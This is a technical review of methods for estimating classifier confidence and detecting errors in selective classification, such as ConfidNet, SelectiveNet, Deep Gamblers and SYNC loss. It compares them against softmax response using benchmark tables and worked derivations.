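The main metric is error AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall for detecting the classifier's errors. As predictions are flagged one at a time, starting with the least confident, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors flagged so far. A random confidence score gets an error AUPR roughly equal to the classifier's error rate, so error AUPR is comparable only between confidence scores for the same classifier.

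Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with softmax response, Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues had proposed in 2018. For Monte Carlo dropout, they used the entropy of the averaged softmax outputs as the score. Trust Score uses stored training examples rather than a trained network, and divides the input's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. If those distances are 3 and 1.5, the score is 2. A score below 1 means that the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one.

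Each cell below gives error AUPR followed by failure AUROC, both in percent. MNIST and SVHN contain images of digits, and CamVid contains road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel.

| Dataset, classifier | Softmax response | Dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7 / 97.1 | 38.2 / 97.2 | 52.2 / 97.5 | 57.4 / 97.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.1 / 98.6 | 38.5 / 98.7 | 35.9 / 98.2 | 45.9 / 98.8 |
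| SVHN, small convolutional | 48.2 / 93.2 | 43.9 / 92.9 | 43.3 / 92.2 | 50.7 / 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.4 / 91.5 | 46.4 / 92.1 | 38.1 / 88.5 | 49.9 / 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.0 / 85.7 | 72.6 / 86.1 | 66.8 / 84.2 | 73.7 / 86.3 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.5 / 84.4 | 49.4 / 84.6 | 20.4 / 68.3 | 50.5 / 85.0 |

ConfidNet has the best result in every row, but the size of its gain depends heavily on the metric. On CIFAR-10, error AUPR rises by 4.6 points and failure AUROC by only 0.6, which puts ConfidNet level with dropout on that metric. On the simplest MNIST classifier, the gains are nearly 20 points and 0.7. Error AUPR depends mostly on the bottom of the ranking, where a few correct predictions among the errors lower the score a lot, and there are few errors on MNIST. Error AUPR therefore matters more to someone who can review only the least confident predictions than to someone who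 wants a good ranking throughout.

To explain why entropy falls short, Corbière and colleagues point out that a correct prediction with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 has the same entropy as an incorrect one with 0.35 and 0.65. But softmax response is also the same in both cases (0.65), as is any other score that ignores which class is which. ConfidNet isn't given the label at test time either, so it can separate the two predictions only if something in the images differs.

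Trust Score did well on the simplest classifier and badly on the larger ones. Corbière and colleagues suspect this is because distances become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces. On CamVid, they also had to shrink the stored set drastically, since every training pixel is a potential neighbour. Trust Score also did badly on newer models. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 corrupted or otherwise shifted test sets each. Trust Score matched or beat softmax response on failure AUROC in only 17 of the 385 combinations of classifier and test set.

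Corbière, Thome and colleagues extended the work in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. They averaged the image classification results over five runs and added AURC as a metric. ConfidNet still beat softmax response on CIFAR-10, raising error AUPR from 48.4% to 53.7% and lowering AURC from 0.0127 to 0.0118. On CIFAR-100, though, dropout had the best AURC, at 0.101 against 0.108 for ConfidNet and 0.113 for softmax response. Much of dropout's advantage comes from accuracy, because averaging many passes also improves the predictions. Subtracting the best AURC possible at each method's accuracy leaves dropout and ConfidNet about equal, at 0.046 and 0.047.

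In the journal version, the benefit of the duplicate encoder varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, the hardest image classification task in the comparison, the dense layers alone add almost no computation but only match softmax response, with an error AUPR of 71.3%. Adding the duplicate raises this to 73.6% but doubles the computation. On the small MNIST network, the dense layers alone reach 44.5%, against 36.1% for softmax response, and the duplicate adds less than a point. Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet with the duplicate still detects errors better than an ensemble of two networks, which needs the same amount of computation. This comparison covers only error detection, so it doesn't count that an ensemble usually makes fewer errors as well.

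### The choice of target and of training data

Training the network to predict the true class probability gave an error AUPR of 49.9% on CIFAR-10. Corbière and colleagues also tried the more obvious target, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, with binary cross-entropy, and got 47.9%. A loss that directly penalizes errors ranked above correct predictions did worse, at 44.0% in the journal version. The normalized target scored lower than the true class probability on CIFAR-10 (48.8%) but higher on CamVid (51.4% against 50.5%).

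Softmax response scored 45.4% on CIFAR-10, so a module trained to predict whether the classifier is right or wrong achieves more than half of ConfidNet's gain. Training a module to predict failures therefore mattered at least as much as choosing the true class probability as its target.

The source of the training examples made a larger difference, and held-out images did not reliably help. Corbière and colleagues set aside 10% of the data to test them, since a network makes few mistakes on images it has already learned, and those mistakes may not resemble later ones. The error AUPR on the simplest MNIST classifier fell from 57.3% to 33.4%, which is worse than softmax response. The other two digit classifiers also ended up slightly below softmax response. The error AUPR fell by one point on CIFAR-10 and rose by 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

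The number of errors explains most of this pattern. A tenth of MNIST's training set is 6,000 images, and a classifier with accuracy above 97% makes fewer than 180 errors on them. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the VGG-16 network correctly classifies 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones, so it makes about 2,000 errors on 45,000 training images and about 1,700 on 5,000 held-out images. The held-out set has nearly as many errors despite being nine times smaller, and its errors are on images the classifier was not trained on.

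### What the module can learn

When the classifier is correct, the true class probability equals the softmax response. For the CIFAR-100 network, the module's target therefore equals the softmax response on more than 95% of the training images, and all the information about failure comes from the rest. If the classifier made no training errors, the module could at best reproduce a number the classifier already outputs.

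Suppose instead that errors are plentiful and training works perfectly. A network trained by squared error learns the average of its target given its input. Let $q_k(x)$ be the real probability of class $k$ given everything the module can see about input $x$, and $p_k(x)$ the probability the classifier gives to that class. The target equals $p_k(x)$ whenever the true class is $k$, so the best possible output is

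$$c^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(x)\, p_k(x).$$

If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, meaning that $p_k = q_k$ for every class and input, this becomes

$$c^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)^2,$$

which needs no module. Anyone can compute it from the softmax outputs.

Even a perfect ConfidNet can rank predictions worse than softmax response does. Suppose a calibrated classifier with three classes outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one image and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for another. A perfect ConfidNet would score each image by the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 0.50 for the first and 0.44 for the second, so it would reject the second image first. But the second prediction is more likely to be right, at 60% versus 50%. Softmax response orders them correctly, as follows from Chow's rule. With two classes, the two scores always give the same ranking. DOCTOR, a post-hoc score from 2021, uses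 this sum of squares in its basic form, so Shin and Kim's results for it are an indirect test on real networks. On a vision transformer, DOCTOR's failure AUROC averaged 85.1% over the shifted test sets, just under the 85.4% for softmax response.

In theory, the right/wrong target is better, because its average given the input is the probability that the prediction is correct, which is what Chow's rule thresholds. But it did worse in the experiments. Corbière and colleagues think the true class probability gives more detailed information when errors are few, because it also distinguishes easy correct predictions from hard ones. On this account, the true class probability is slightly the wrong target but is easier to learn when there are few errors. The CamVid result fits this explanation less well, because the right/wrong target still trailed by 1.6 points there even though every pixel is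 an example.

A separate module such as ConfidNet can do better than the softmax outputs when the classifier is miscalibrated in a way that the features reveal. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs outputs (0.9, 0.1) for two photographs, one taken by day and one at night, so their softmax responses tie. Among photographs with this output, the classifier is right on 90% of those taken by day and 60% of those taken at night. ConfidNet's optimal output is the expected true class probability, which is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ by day and $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$ at night. It would therefore reject the night photograph first, if the features show whether it is dark.

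In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a broad class of losses, every such advantage has this form. They study loss prediction, which means estimating a classifier's loss on a given input. ConfidNet is an example because it predicts the true class probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the ordinary classification loss. Their main results concern two-class problems, where the classifier gives probability $p$ to class 1. Under the squared loss $(y-p)^2$, $p$ implies an expected loss of $p(1-p)$. A loss predictor's advantage is the amount by which its squared error is lower than that of using $p(1-p)$ as the estimate.

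The proof shows that an advantage of $\alpha$ implies a weighted group of inputs on which the probabilities are off by at least $\alpha/2$ on average. Conversely, suitable miscalibration of size $\beta$ on a group that the loss predictor can identify allows an advantage of at least $\beta^2$. Gollakota and colleagues tested this on two tables of bank data. Loss predictors gained more for poorly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, and almost nothing for logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks.

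It follows that a module that reads a network's own features either adds little to the built-in estimate or detects a flaw that could be repaired in the classifier with the same information. For example, if the classifier is overconfident on the night photographs, one could lower its probabilities for them and go back to softmax response. Rabanser and Papernot apply the theorem to the 0/1 errors of selective classification. They also found that calibrators that use features improve the ranking.

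There are still good reasons to train a module. The classifier may belong to someone else or be too expensive to retrain, so the module can compensate for a flaw that the user can't fix directly. A stronger reason is that a module can use information the classifier never had. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier and has its patients' medical histories, which the developer lacked. Features from a different pretrained model can also supply new information. ConfidNet's dense layers receive only the features that the classifier's final layer receives, which may explain why they achieved so little on CIFAR-100. The duplicate encoder starts from the same image but can compute features that the original encoder doesn't.

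### What the features hold beyond softmax response

Shin and Kim looked for the useful part of the features directly, without training a predictor. On a vision transformer, distances that take the predicted class into account detected errors better than distances to the whole training set, by 5.6 points of failure AUROC. When they combined each distance with softmax response, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points. The distances mostly measured how well the input fits its class, which softmax response already reflects.

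CANARY finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from an input to the hundredth-nearest training image of its predicted class. It then combines this distance with softmax response, using a single weight tuned on held-out data. Adding the distance raised the average failure AUROC over the shifted test sets from 83.2% to 84.1% for EfficientNet-B4, the weakest of the three classifiers in the main comparison, but only from 85.4% to 85.5% for the vision transformer.

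The gains were larger where softmax response was worse, even within one architecture. Two versions of the same vision transformer that differed only in fine-tuning gained 0.42 and 0.08 points, with the larger gain going to the one with the weaker softmax response. This fits the theory well, since there is more to add when a classifier's own confidence leaves more out. CANARY stores about 0.6 gigabytes of training features for ImageNet and needs almost no extra time per image. Learned predictors could still do better, because CANARY uses the classifier's errors only to tune that single weight and so can learn very little about what those errors have in common. In particular, it misses inputs that look entirely typical of the wrong class. But a second encoder is now harder to justify, because a learned module has to beat softmax response plus a distance.

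### Too few errors to learn from

In the journal version, Corbière and colleagues call the small number of training errors a limitation and suggest producing more, for instance with aggressive data augmentation. Several later methods took this approach, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes training on synthesized failures as an effective strategy.

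The shortage of errors looked severe on ImageNet, where Luo, Wong and colleagues trained large failure predictors on the outputs of a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 (*Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, 2021). With the true class probability as the target, the predictor labeled all of the transformer's errors trustworthy, though they made up about 16% of its predictions. Predictors with a right/wrong target failed in nearly the same way. Luo and colleagues proposed a loss with separate slopes for correct and wrong predictions, so that the rare errors can have a stronger effect on training.

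Their test is stricter than abstention requires. For the true class probability, it counted a prediction as untrustworthy only if its score fell below $1/K$, which is 0.001 on ImageNet. Even a perfect ConfidNet would seldom output a score that low, because that would require near certainty that the classifier had given the correct class almost no probability. A system that abstains can set its threshold anywhere, so the share of errors below a fixed cutoff is weak evidence of how well the scores rank predictions.

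Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *$TCP_\alpha$*, changed both the target and the training. They worked on Indian classical music, where a network identifies which of 12 ragas (melodic frameworks) a 30-second clip belongs to and makes about one error for every eight correct predictions. Their target is 1 for a correct prediction. For an error it is

$$\frac{p^*}{\hat p + p^* + \alpha},$$

where $p^*$ is the true class probability, $\hat p$ is the softmax response and $\alpha \ge 0$ is a constant. Since $p^*$ is below both $\hat p$ and $1/2$ on any error, the target for errors stays below $1/(2(1+\alpha))$. At $\alpha = 0$ the gap between errors and correct predictions is already $1/2$, whatever the number of classes. That removes the overlap in the true class probability, and also a weakness of the normalized target, which gets arbitrarily close to 1 on an error where the top two classes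 nearly tie.

The confidence head has two dense layers on top of the frozen classifier. Each training batch of 64 included 20 examples the classifier had misclassified, reused as needed, and those from rarer classes were weighted more heavily.

| Score | Error AUPR | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 50.6% | 83.6% |
| True class probability, ordinary batches | 25.4% | 85.1% |
| True class probability, balanced batches | 83.1% | 97.4% |
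| New target, ordinary batches | 74.3% | 91.3% |
| New target, balanced batches | 96.0% | 99.5% |

When trained on ordinary batches, a ConfidNet-style head had half the error AUPR of softmax response, though its failure AUROC was slightly higher. Switching to balanced batches, with no other change, more than tripled its error AUPR. If this carries over to other tasks, much of the apparent weakness of learned predictors came from how they were trained.

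I would put less weight on the guaranteed separation, because a plain right/wrong target separates the two groups even further. Singh and colleagues argue that their graded values carry richer information, and right/wrong training did much worse in their comparison, with an error AUPR of 25.9%. But the batches and the loss probably explain more of that difference than the graded values do, because the graded target approaches the right/wrong target as $\alpha$ grows. At $\alpha = 5$, every error has a target below 0.084, and the head still reached 90.4%.

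If a small head can almost always detect a wrong prediction from the classifier's features, as the failure AUROC of 99.5% suggests, the classifier is making poor use of those features. Gollakota and colleagues' argument implies that the same information should improve the classifier itself. It would be worth trying this before concluding that abstention is the best use of the information.

### Moving to new data

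A failure predictor learns the mistakes of one classifier on one kind of data, and those mistakes can change when the data does. ConDA, the largest addition in the journal version, deals with such a change for a network that labels the pixels of street scenes. It adapts the network from labeled video-game images to unlabeled real photographs. The network labels the photographs, a confidence score selects which pixels to trust, and a new network trains on those. This selection is a form of abstention, because the rejected pixels are left out of the training.

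On this task, plain ConfidNet led to an average overlap of 47.6% between predicted and true regions, below the 48.5% reached by an earlier method that selected pixels by softmax response. Corbière and colleagues then had the confidence network process the image at several scales, and trained it against a second network that classified images as real or synthetic from their confidence maps. With both changes, the overlap rose to 49.9%. Most of the improvement came from the adversarial training, which makes confidence on real photographs more like confidence on the game images.

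Singh and colleagues found that a confidence head can perform poorly on new data if it isn't adapted. They applied the classifier and confidence head from their first music collection to a second one with different recording conditions. Softmax response had a failure AUROC of 80.6% on the second collection, while the head's fell from nearly perfect on the original recordings to 62.6%. Fine-tuning the head on labels for 5% of the new collection's training samples raised its AUROC to 98.2%, with the classifier unchanged.

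## Training a selection head, then discarding it: SelectiveNet and its re-examination

ConfidNet leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. In the same year, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argued in *SelectiveNet* for training the classifier and the confidence score together. They give the example of an exam with ten questions, each on a different topic, where students choose any five to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, Bob studies all ten, and Alice probably gets the higher grade. Similarly, a network that will abstain on 30% of its inputs could devote its capacity to the other 70%.

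SelectiveNet beat softmax response in its original tests, and two later methods beat SelectiveNet. In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Feng, Ahmed and colleagues trained models with SelectiveNet and the two later methods, then ranked the predictions by softmax response instead of the learned confidence scores, which reduced errors.

### Three heads and their loss

SelectiveNet has a shared body that turns an image into features, which feed into three output heads. The prediction head $f$ outputs class probabilities. The selection head $g$ has one hidden layer of 512 units and outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. The auxiliary head $h$ is a second classifier used only in training.

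For a batch of $m$ examples, let $\hat\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g(x_i)$ be the average selection score, which stands in for coverage, and let $c$ be the target coverage. With cross-entropy as the loss $\ell$, the network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left[\frac{\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max(0,\ c - \hat\phi)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

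The fraction is the selective loss, which is the average loss weighted by each example's selection score. Suppose two examples have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. If both have a score of 1, the selective loss is 1.05. Lowering the second score to 0.1 cuts the selective loss to 0.27, although the classifier hasn't improved.

The coverage penalty stops the head from doing this to every difficult example. It is zero when the average score is at least $c$, and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. Geifman and El-Yaniv set its weight $\lambda$ to 32.

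The last term, the auxiliary loss, counts every example equally. Without it, the network would focus on a fraction $c$ of the training set before learning basic visual features, and Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that it would tend to overfit to the wrong subset. They give the auxiliary loss half the total weight ($\alpha = 0.5$).

Differentiating the bracketed part with respect to one selection score shows what the head learns. When $\hat\phi$ is slightly below $c$, training raises the score of every example whose loss is below

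$$\hat R + 2\lambda\hat\phi\,(c - \hat\phi)$$

and lowers the rest, where $\hat R$ is the current selective loss. With $c = 0.70$, $\hat\phi = 0.69$ and $\hat R$ near zero, the cutoff is a loss of 0.44, or a true class probability of 0.64. So the head learns a yes/no version of ConfidNet's target, with a cutoff that depends on the target coverage. It has little incentive to put the accepted examples in any particular order.

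SelectiveNet needs a separate network for each target coverage. Even then, the selection head misses its target on new data. A network trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 accepted 77% of the test images at the natural cutoff of 0.5, so Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the threshold using unlabelled held-out images. Networks also perform worse at coverages they weren't trained for. At 70% coverage, a network trained for 90% had a selective risk of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70% and 0.42% for softmax response on an ordinary classifier.

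At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had a lower selective risk than softmax response, 0.86% versus 1.05% on CIFAR-10 and 0.35% versus 0.68% on photographs of cats and dogs. The CIFAR-10 gain is about 15 fewer errors among 8,000 accepted images. More importantly, the softmax response came from a different network, trained in the ordinary way. SelectiveNet's lower risk might therefore come from a head that ranked predictions better or from a classifier that made fewer mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv list the same full-coverage error, 6.79%, for every method on CIFAR-10, which hides any difference between the classifiers.

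### An extra class for abstaining

The two later methods add an extra class to the classifier's output instead of a selection head, and use that class's probability, $p_a$, as the signal to abstain. Each needs only one network for all coverages.

*Deep Gamblers* (2019) borrows its loss from portfolio theory. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_a}{o}\right),$$

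where the payoff $o$ is a constant between 1 and the number of classes. Probability placed on abstaining is like money a gambler keeps in reserve, since it pays something whichever class turns out to be right. Suppose the network gives the correct class 0.1 and $o = 2$. With another 0.8 in reserve the loss is 0.69, but with that 0.8 on a wrong class it is 2.30.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, started from a different problem, training data with wrong labels. Their method keeps a running target for each training image. The target begins as the label and then moves gradually towards the network's own predictions. If $t$ is the target's current weight on the labelled class, the loss is

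$$-\,t \log p_y - (1-t)\log p_a.$$

For a fixed $t$, the minimum is at $p_y = t$ and $p_a = 1 - t$. The abstention output therefore learns one minus a time-averaged true class probability, which makes it similar to ConfidNet. If the network's predictions repeatedly disagree with an image's label, that image gets a low $t$, and the network stops fitting the label.

At 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report a selective risk of 1.93%, compared with 2.19% for Deep Gamblers, 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.89% for softmax response on an ordinary classifier. But their network and the Deep Gamblers network also made fewer errors at full coverage (6.05% and 6.12%, against 6.79%), so part of the improvement evidently came from more accurate classification rather than from better choices about when to abstain.

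### The same networks without their selectors

Feng and colleagues separated the two effects as follows:

1. Train a network with one of the three methods.
2. Ignore the selection head, or delete the abstention logit and recompute the softmax over the original classes.
3. Rank the predictions by softmax response.
4. Set the threshold on validation data to reach the desired coverage.

The network and its predicted classes stay the same, so any change in selective risk comes from the confidence score. Feng and colleagues ran the main comparison on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-34 and three training runs. They trained a new SelectiveNet for each coverage, as its designers recommend. In the table, each pair gives the selective risk with the method's own score, then with softmax response on the same network. The last column gives the risk with softmax response on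 a plain classifier.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.77% | 13.49% | 13.58% | 14.32% |
| 90% | 9.44% / 7.89% | 8.42% / 8.11% | 8.80% / 8.04% | 8.96% |
| 80% | 6.00% / 4.47% | 5.21% / 4.52% | 5.20% / 4.46% | 4.99% |
| 70% | 3.38% / 2.21% | 3.30% / 2.58% | 2.71% / 2.33% | 2.83% |
| 50% | 1.05% / 0.85% | 1.55% / 1.31% | 1.18% / 0.88% | 1.08% |
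| 30% | 1.04% / 0.64% | 1.09% / 0.96% | 0.67% / 0.59% | 0.60% |

Softmax response had the lower average risk in every pair. At 80% coverage, even the plain classifier beat all three methods when they used their own scores. At that coverage, SelectiveNet's training lowered risk by about half a percentage point, from 4.99% to 4.47%, but using its selection head instead of softmax response raised risk by about 1.5 points, to 6.00%.

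Feng and colleagues conclude that the three methods succeeded because their classifiers were better. Accuracy at full coverage supports this: the plain classifier reached 85.7%, and the others reached 86.2% to 86.5%. They fault the learned scores for their extra parameters, which can fail to generalize independently of the classifier. Their examples include images that SelectiveNet's selection head accepted even though the classifier was wrong and unsure.

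The difference in accuracy is too small to explain the whole gain, though. In relative terms, SelectiveNet's full-coverage error is 4% lower than the plain classifier's, but its selective risk at 70% coverage with softmax response is 22% lower. The 22% figure is noisy, since the risk of 2.21% has a standard deviation of 0.37 points. The special training seems to have improved the order of the softmax responses as well as the number of correct predictions. Rabanser and Papernot give a reason to expect this, which is that a classifier's softmax response tends to get closer to the correct order as its probabilities get closer to the true ones.

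SelectiveNet's full-coverage figure is also weaker evidence of how accurate the networks trained for 70% or 80% coverage are. Feng and colleagues trained one network per coverage level, and if they did so at full coverage too, the figure comes from a different network, trained to accept every input.

The networks trained for very low coverage were much worse. SelectiveNet's error was about 49% when trained for 20% coverage and 99% when trained for 10%, which is chance level with 100 classes. Softmax response did no better on the network trained for 10%, so the classifier itself had failed. Feng and colleagues suspect that the loss lets the network disregard most of the training set with little penalty. Only the selective loss trains the prediction head, and at a target of 10% that loss can exclude nine examples in ten.

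SelectiveNet also takes the longest to train of the three. Feng and colleagues needed 2.75 days to train each SelectiveNet network on ImageNet100, so at one network per coverage, the nine coverages from 10% to 90% would take about 25 days. Self-Adaptive Training took two days for all nine. Replacing the learned score with softmax response requires no extra training and works on a network already in use.

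### Making predictions more decisive

Feng and colleagues added one change to the training itself. They noticed that SelectiveNet gives a low weight to the examples it rejects, much as a simple approach to semi-supervised learning ignores the examples that have no labels. A standard remedy there is to make the network's predictions more decisive on all examples. They do this by adding the entropy of the class probabilities to the loss:

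$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L} + \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes and zero when one class has all of it. The weight $\beta$ has to be small, because the term also encourages confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1. At $\beta = 0.01$, which Feng and colleagues used in most experiments, the entropy term pushes the logits in the wrong direction, but its gradient is only about 0.2% as large as the cross-entropy gradient pushing them in the right one.

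They tested the term with Self-Adaptive Training, the strongest of the three methods at the time. Food101 has photographs of 101 dishes, and StanfordCars has 196 classes of cars with only about 40 training images each. On ImageNet they changed the score and the loss together, so those results can't show how much each change contributed.

| Dataset, coverage | Abstention output | Softmax response, same network | Softmax response, entropy term added |
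|---|---|---|---|
| Food101, 100% | 16.41% | 16.41% | 16.32% |
| Food101, 90% | 11.87% | 10.84% | 10.77% |
| Food101, 70% | 4.89% | 3.52% | 3.52% |
| Food101, 50% | 1.38% | 1.06% | 0.96% |
| StanfordCars, 100% | 37.68% | 37.68% | 32.49% |
| StanfordCars, 90% | 32.34% | 32.04% | 26.60% |
| StanfordCars, 70% | 21.34% | 20.70% | 15.84% |
| StanfordCars, 50% | 11.59% | 10.25% | 7.00% |
| ImageNet, 100% | 27.41% | – | 27.27% |
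| ImageNet, 90% | 22.67% | – | 21.57% |
| ImageNet, 70% | 13.88% | – | 12.34% |
| ImageNet, 50% | 6.82% | – | 5.57% |

Nearly all of the improvement on Food101 came from discarding the abstention output, while most of the improvement on StanfordCars came from the entropy term. The term reduced error there by five points even at full coverage, so it mainly produced a better classifier. At 70% coverage, it lowered selective risk by 4.9 points with a ResNet-34 but by only 1.4 points with the smaller ShuffleNet.

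The entropy term improved softmax response but did little for the abstention output. On ImageNet100 at 70% coverage, it lowered selective risk from 2.33% to 1.81% with softmax response, and from 2.71% to 2.61% with the abstention output. This fits the finding of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues that label smoothing, which makes predictions less decisive, harms the ranking by softmax response.

If the classifier is what matters, it should be possible to improve abstention by improving the classifier's features, without a learned selector. Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*. Their loss pulls each training image's features towards those of images the network has correctly assigned to the same class, and pushes them away from those of images it has wrongly assigned to that class. The loss gives more weight to confident predictions.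 With softmax response as the score, they report lower selective risk than Self-Adaptive Training with the entropy term at almost every coverage on four datasets, including ImageNet.

### Could a different head help?

Feng and colleagues recommend that future work base confidence scores on the classifier itself. Their experiment supports this as a default, but it tested only three learned scores, all with the same two limitations. Each score uses features it shares with the classifier and is trained on the same images, most of which a large network eventually classifies correctly. Gollakota and colleagues proved that a predictor with no extra information can beat the classifier's own confidence only by exploiting miscalibration. A second encoder, features from another model, or the error-rich training batches of Singh and colleagues might still produce a useful score.

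The experiment also replaced one score with the other and never combined them. A head that ranks worse than softmax response overall may still catch some errors that softmax response misses. Rabanser and Papernot allow for this in their analysis, where a suitable extra head can reduce ranking errors even if the classifier does not improve.

In theory, discarding the abstention output could even do harm. Suppose Deep Gamblers is trained with $o = 2$ and an image has true class probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is lowest when the network puts 0.6 on the top class, 0.4 on abstaining and nothing on the other two classes. For an image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the best values are 0.2 on the top class and 0.8 on abstaining. The abstention output ranks these two images correctly, but deleting it and rescaling the class outputs gives both images a softmax response of 1, which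 no longer distinguishes them.

Since softmax response won on ImageNet100, real networks must be some way from this ideal. Feng and colleagues found only one case where softmax response did worse, also with Deep Gamblers. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, Deep Gamblers' own score had a selective risk of 0.30%, against 0.43% for softmax response. That is about 21 errors against 30 among 7,000 images, and they reasonably draw no conclusions from it.

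### SYNC loss: softmax response as a teacher

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, tried to repair SelectiveNet's head. They trace its weakness to the training loss, which is low for almost every image once the network fits its training set and so no longer shows which images are hard. They add a term that ties the selection score to softmax response during training:

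$$\mu\left(g(x) - \bigl(\max_k p_k\bigr)^{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

The constant $\mu$ weights the term. The exponent $\gamma$ changes how strict the target is, so a softmax response of 0.5 becomes a target of 0.71 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.18 at $\gamma = 2.5$. The term also affects the classifier by pulling softmax response towards the selection score.

Each pair below gives selective risk with the selection head, then with softmax response.

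| Dataset, coverage | SelectiveNet | SelectiveNet with SYNC loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 90% | 16.27% / 15.69% | 14.79% / 15.17% |
| ImageNet-100, 70% | 8.27% / 8.45% | 7.33% / 8.95% |
| ImageNet-100, 50% | 5.51% / 4.51% | 3.25% / 5.60% |
| ImageNet-100, 20% | 4.37% / 0.93% | 1.27% / 2.33% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 17.66% / 16.40% | 17.34% / 15.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 12.14% / 8.90% | 9.31% / 8.13% |
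| CIFAR-100, 50% | 10.38% / 4.18% | 3.96% / 3.52% |
| Stanford Cars, 90% | 34.28% / 34.16% | 33.22% / 33.18% |
| Stanford Cars, 70% | 23.71% / 23.08% | 22.72% / 23.05% |
| Stanford Cars, 50% | 15.53% / 15.43% | 15.26% / 15.17% |

On ImageNet-100, the repaired head beat softmax response on the same network at every coverage shown, so a selection head can help. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than the original head but still worse than softmax response at these coverages. On Stanford Cars, the repaired head and softmax response performed about equally well.

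Part of the selection head's win on ImageNet-100 arises because the SYNC loss also made softmax response worse there. At 50% coverage, the risk with softmax response is 4.51% for ordinary SelectiveNet and 5.60% with the SYNC loss. Measured against the better softmax response result, the head's advantage shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.3, and at 20% coverage it disappears. The SYNC network is slightly more accurate at full coverage despite its worse softmax response, so full-coverage accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well a network will abstain.

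It is not obvious why the head should beat softmax response, the score it imitates. If the head matched its target exactly, it would rank inputs just as softmax response does, because raising softmax response to a positive power preserves order. Its advantage must come from the rest of SelectiveNet's loss or from how its output differs from the target on new images. Mishra and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-100 gives a better calibrated softmax response to learn from, but they don't test this.

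The CIFAR-100 results also depend on tuning. Mishra and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.5$ for the head and $\gamma = 2.5$ for softmax response, so each pair in the SYNC column for that dataset compares two different networks. In a separate test at 60% coverage, the head's selective risk was 6.2% at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 12.8% at $\gamma = 2.5$.

The baselines were weak as well. The plain classifier had an error of 21.8% on ImageNet-100, compared with 14.3% for the one Feng and colleagues trained on their 100-class subset. Deep Gamblers' abstention output hardly worked, with selective risk staying near 19% as coverage fell from 90% to 20%. Mishra and colleagues also give no selective risks for a plain classifier ranked by softmax response, the control that had outperformed the earlier heads. The SYNC head has not yet been shown to beat that control on a classifier as accurate as the one Feng and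 colleagues used.

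## Repairing the classifier's own confidence after training

The learned selectors of 2019 and 2020 performed worse than softmax response, but softmax response is a poor confidence score on many newer networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL, though otherwise accurate, cannot reach a 2% error rate at any coverage with it. In 2023, Cattelan and Silva replaced softmax response with another score computed from the same logits, without retraining the network, and it reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. They tested more than 20 such repairs on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers to see how common the fault is and what fixes it.

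### Six scores from one set of logits

The study starts from six scores that need no tuning, given here in terms of the logits $z_k$ and the softmax probabilities $p_k$:

- Softmax response is the highest probability.
- The softmax margin is the highest probability minus the second highest.
- The maximum logit is the highest $z_k$.
- The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest.
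- Negative entropy is $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$.
- The negative Gini index is $\sum_k p_k^2 - 1$, which ranks inputs exactly as DOCTOR's sum of squares does.

The logit margin is the oldest of these in practical use. Yann LeCun and colleagues rejected doubtful handwritten digits with it around 1990.

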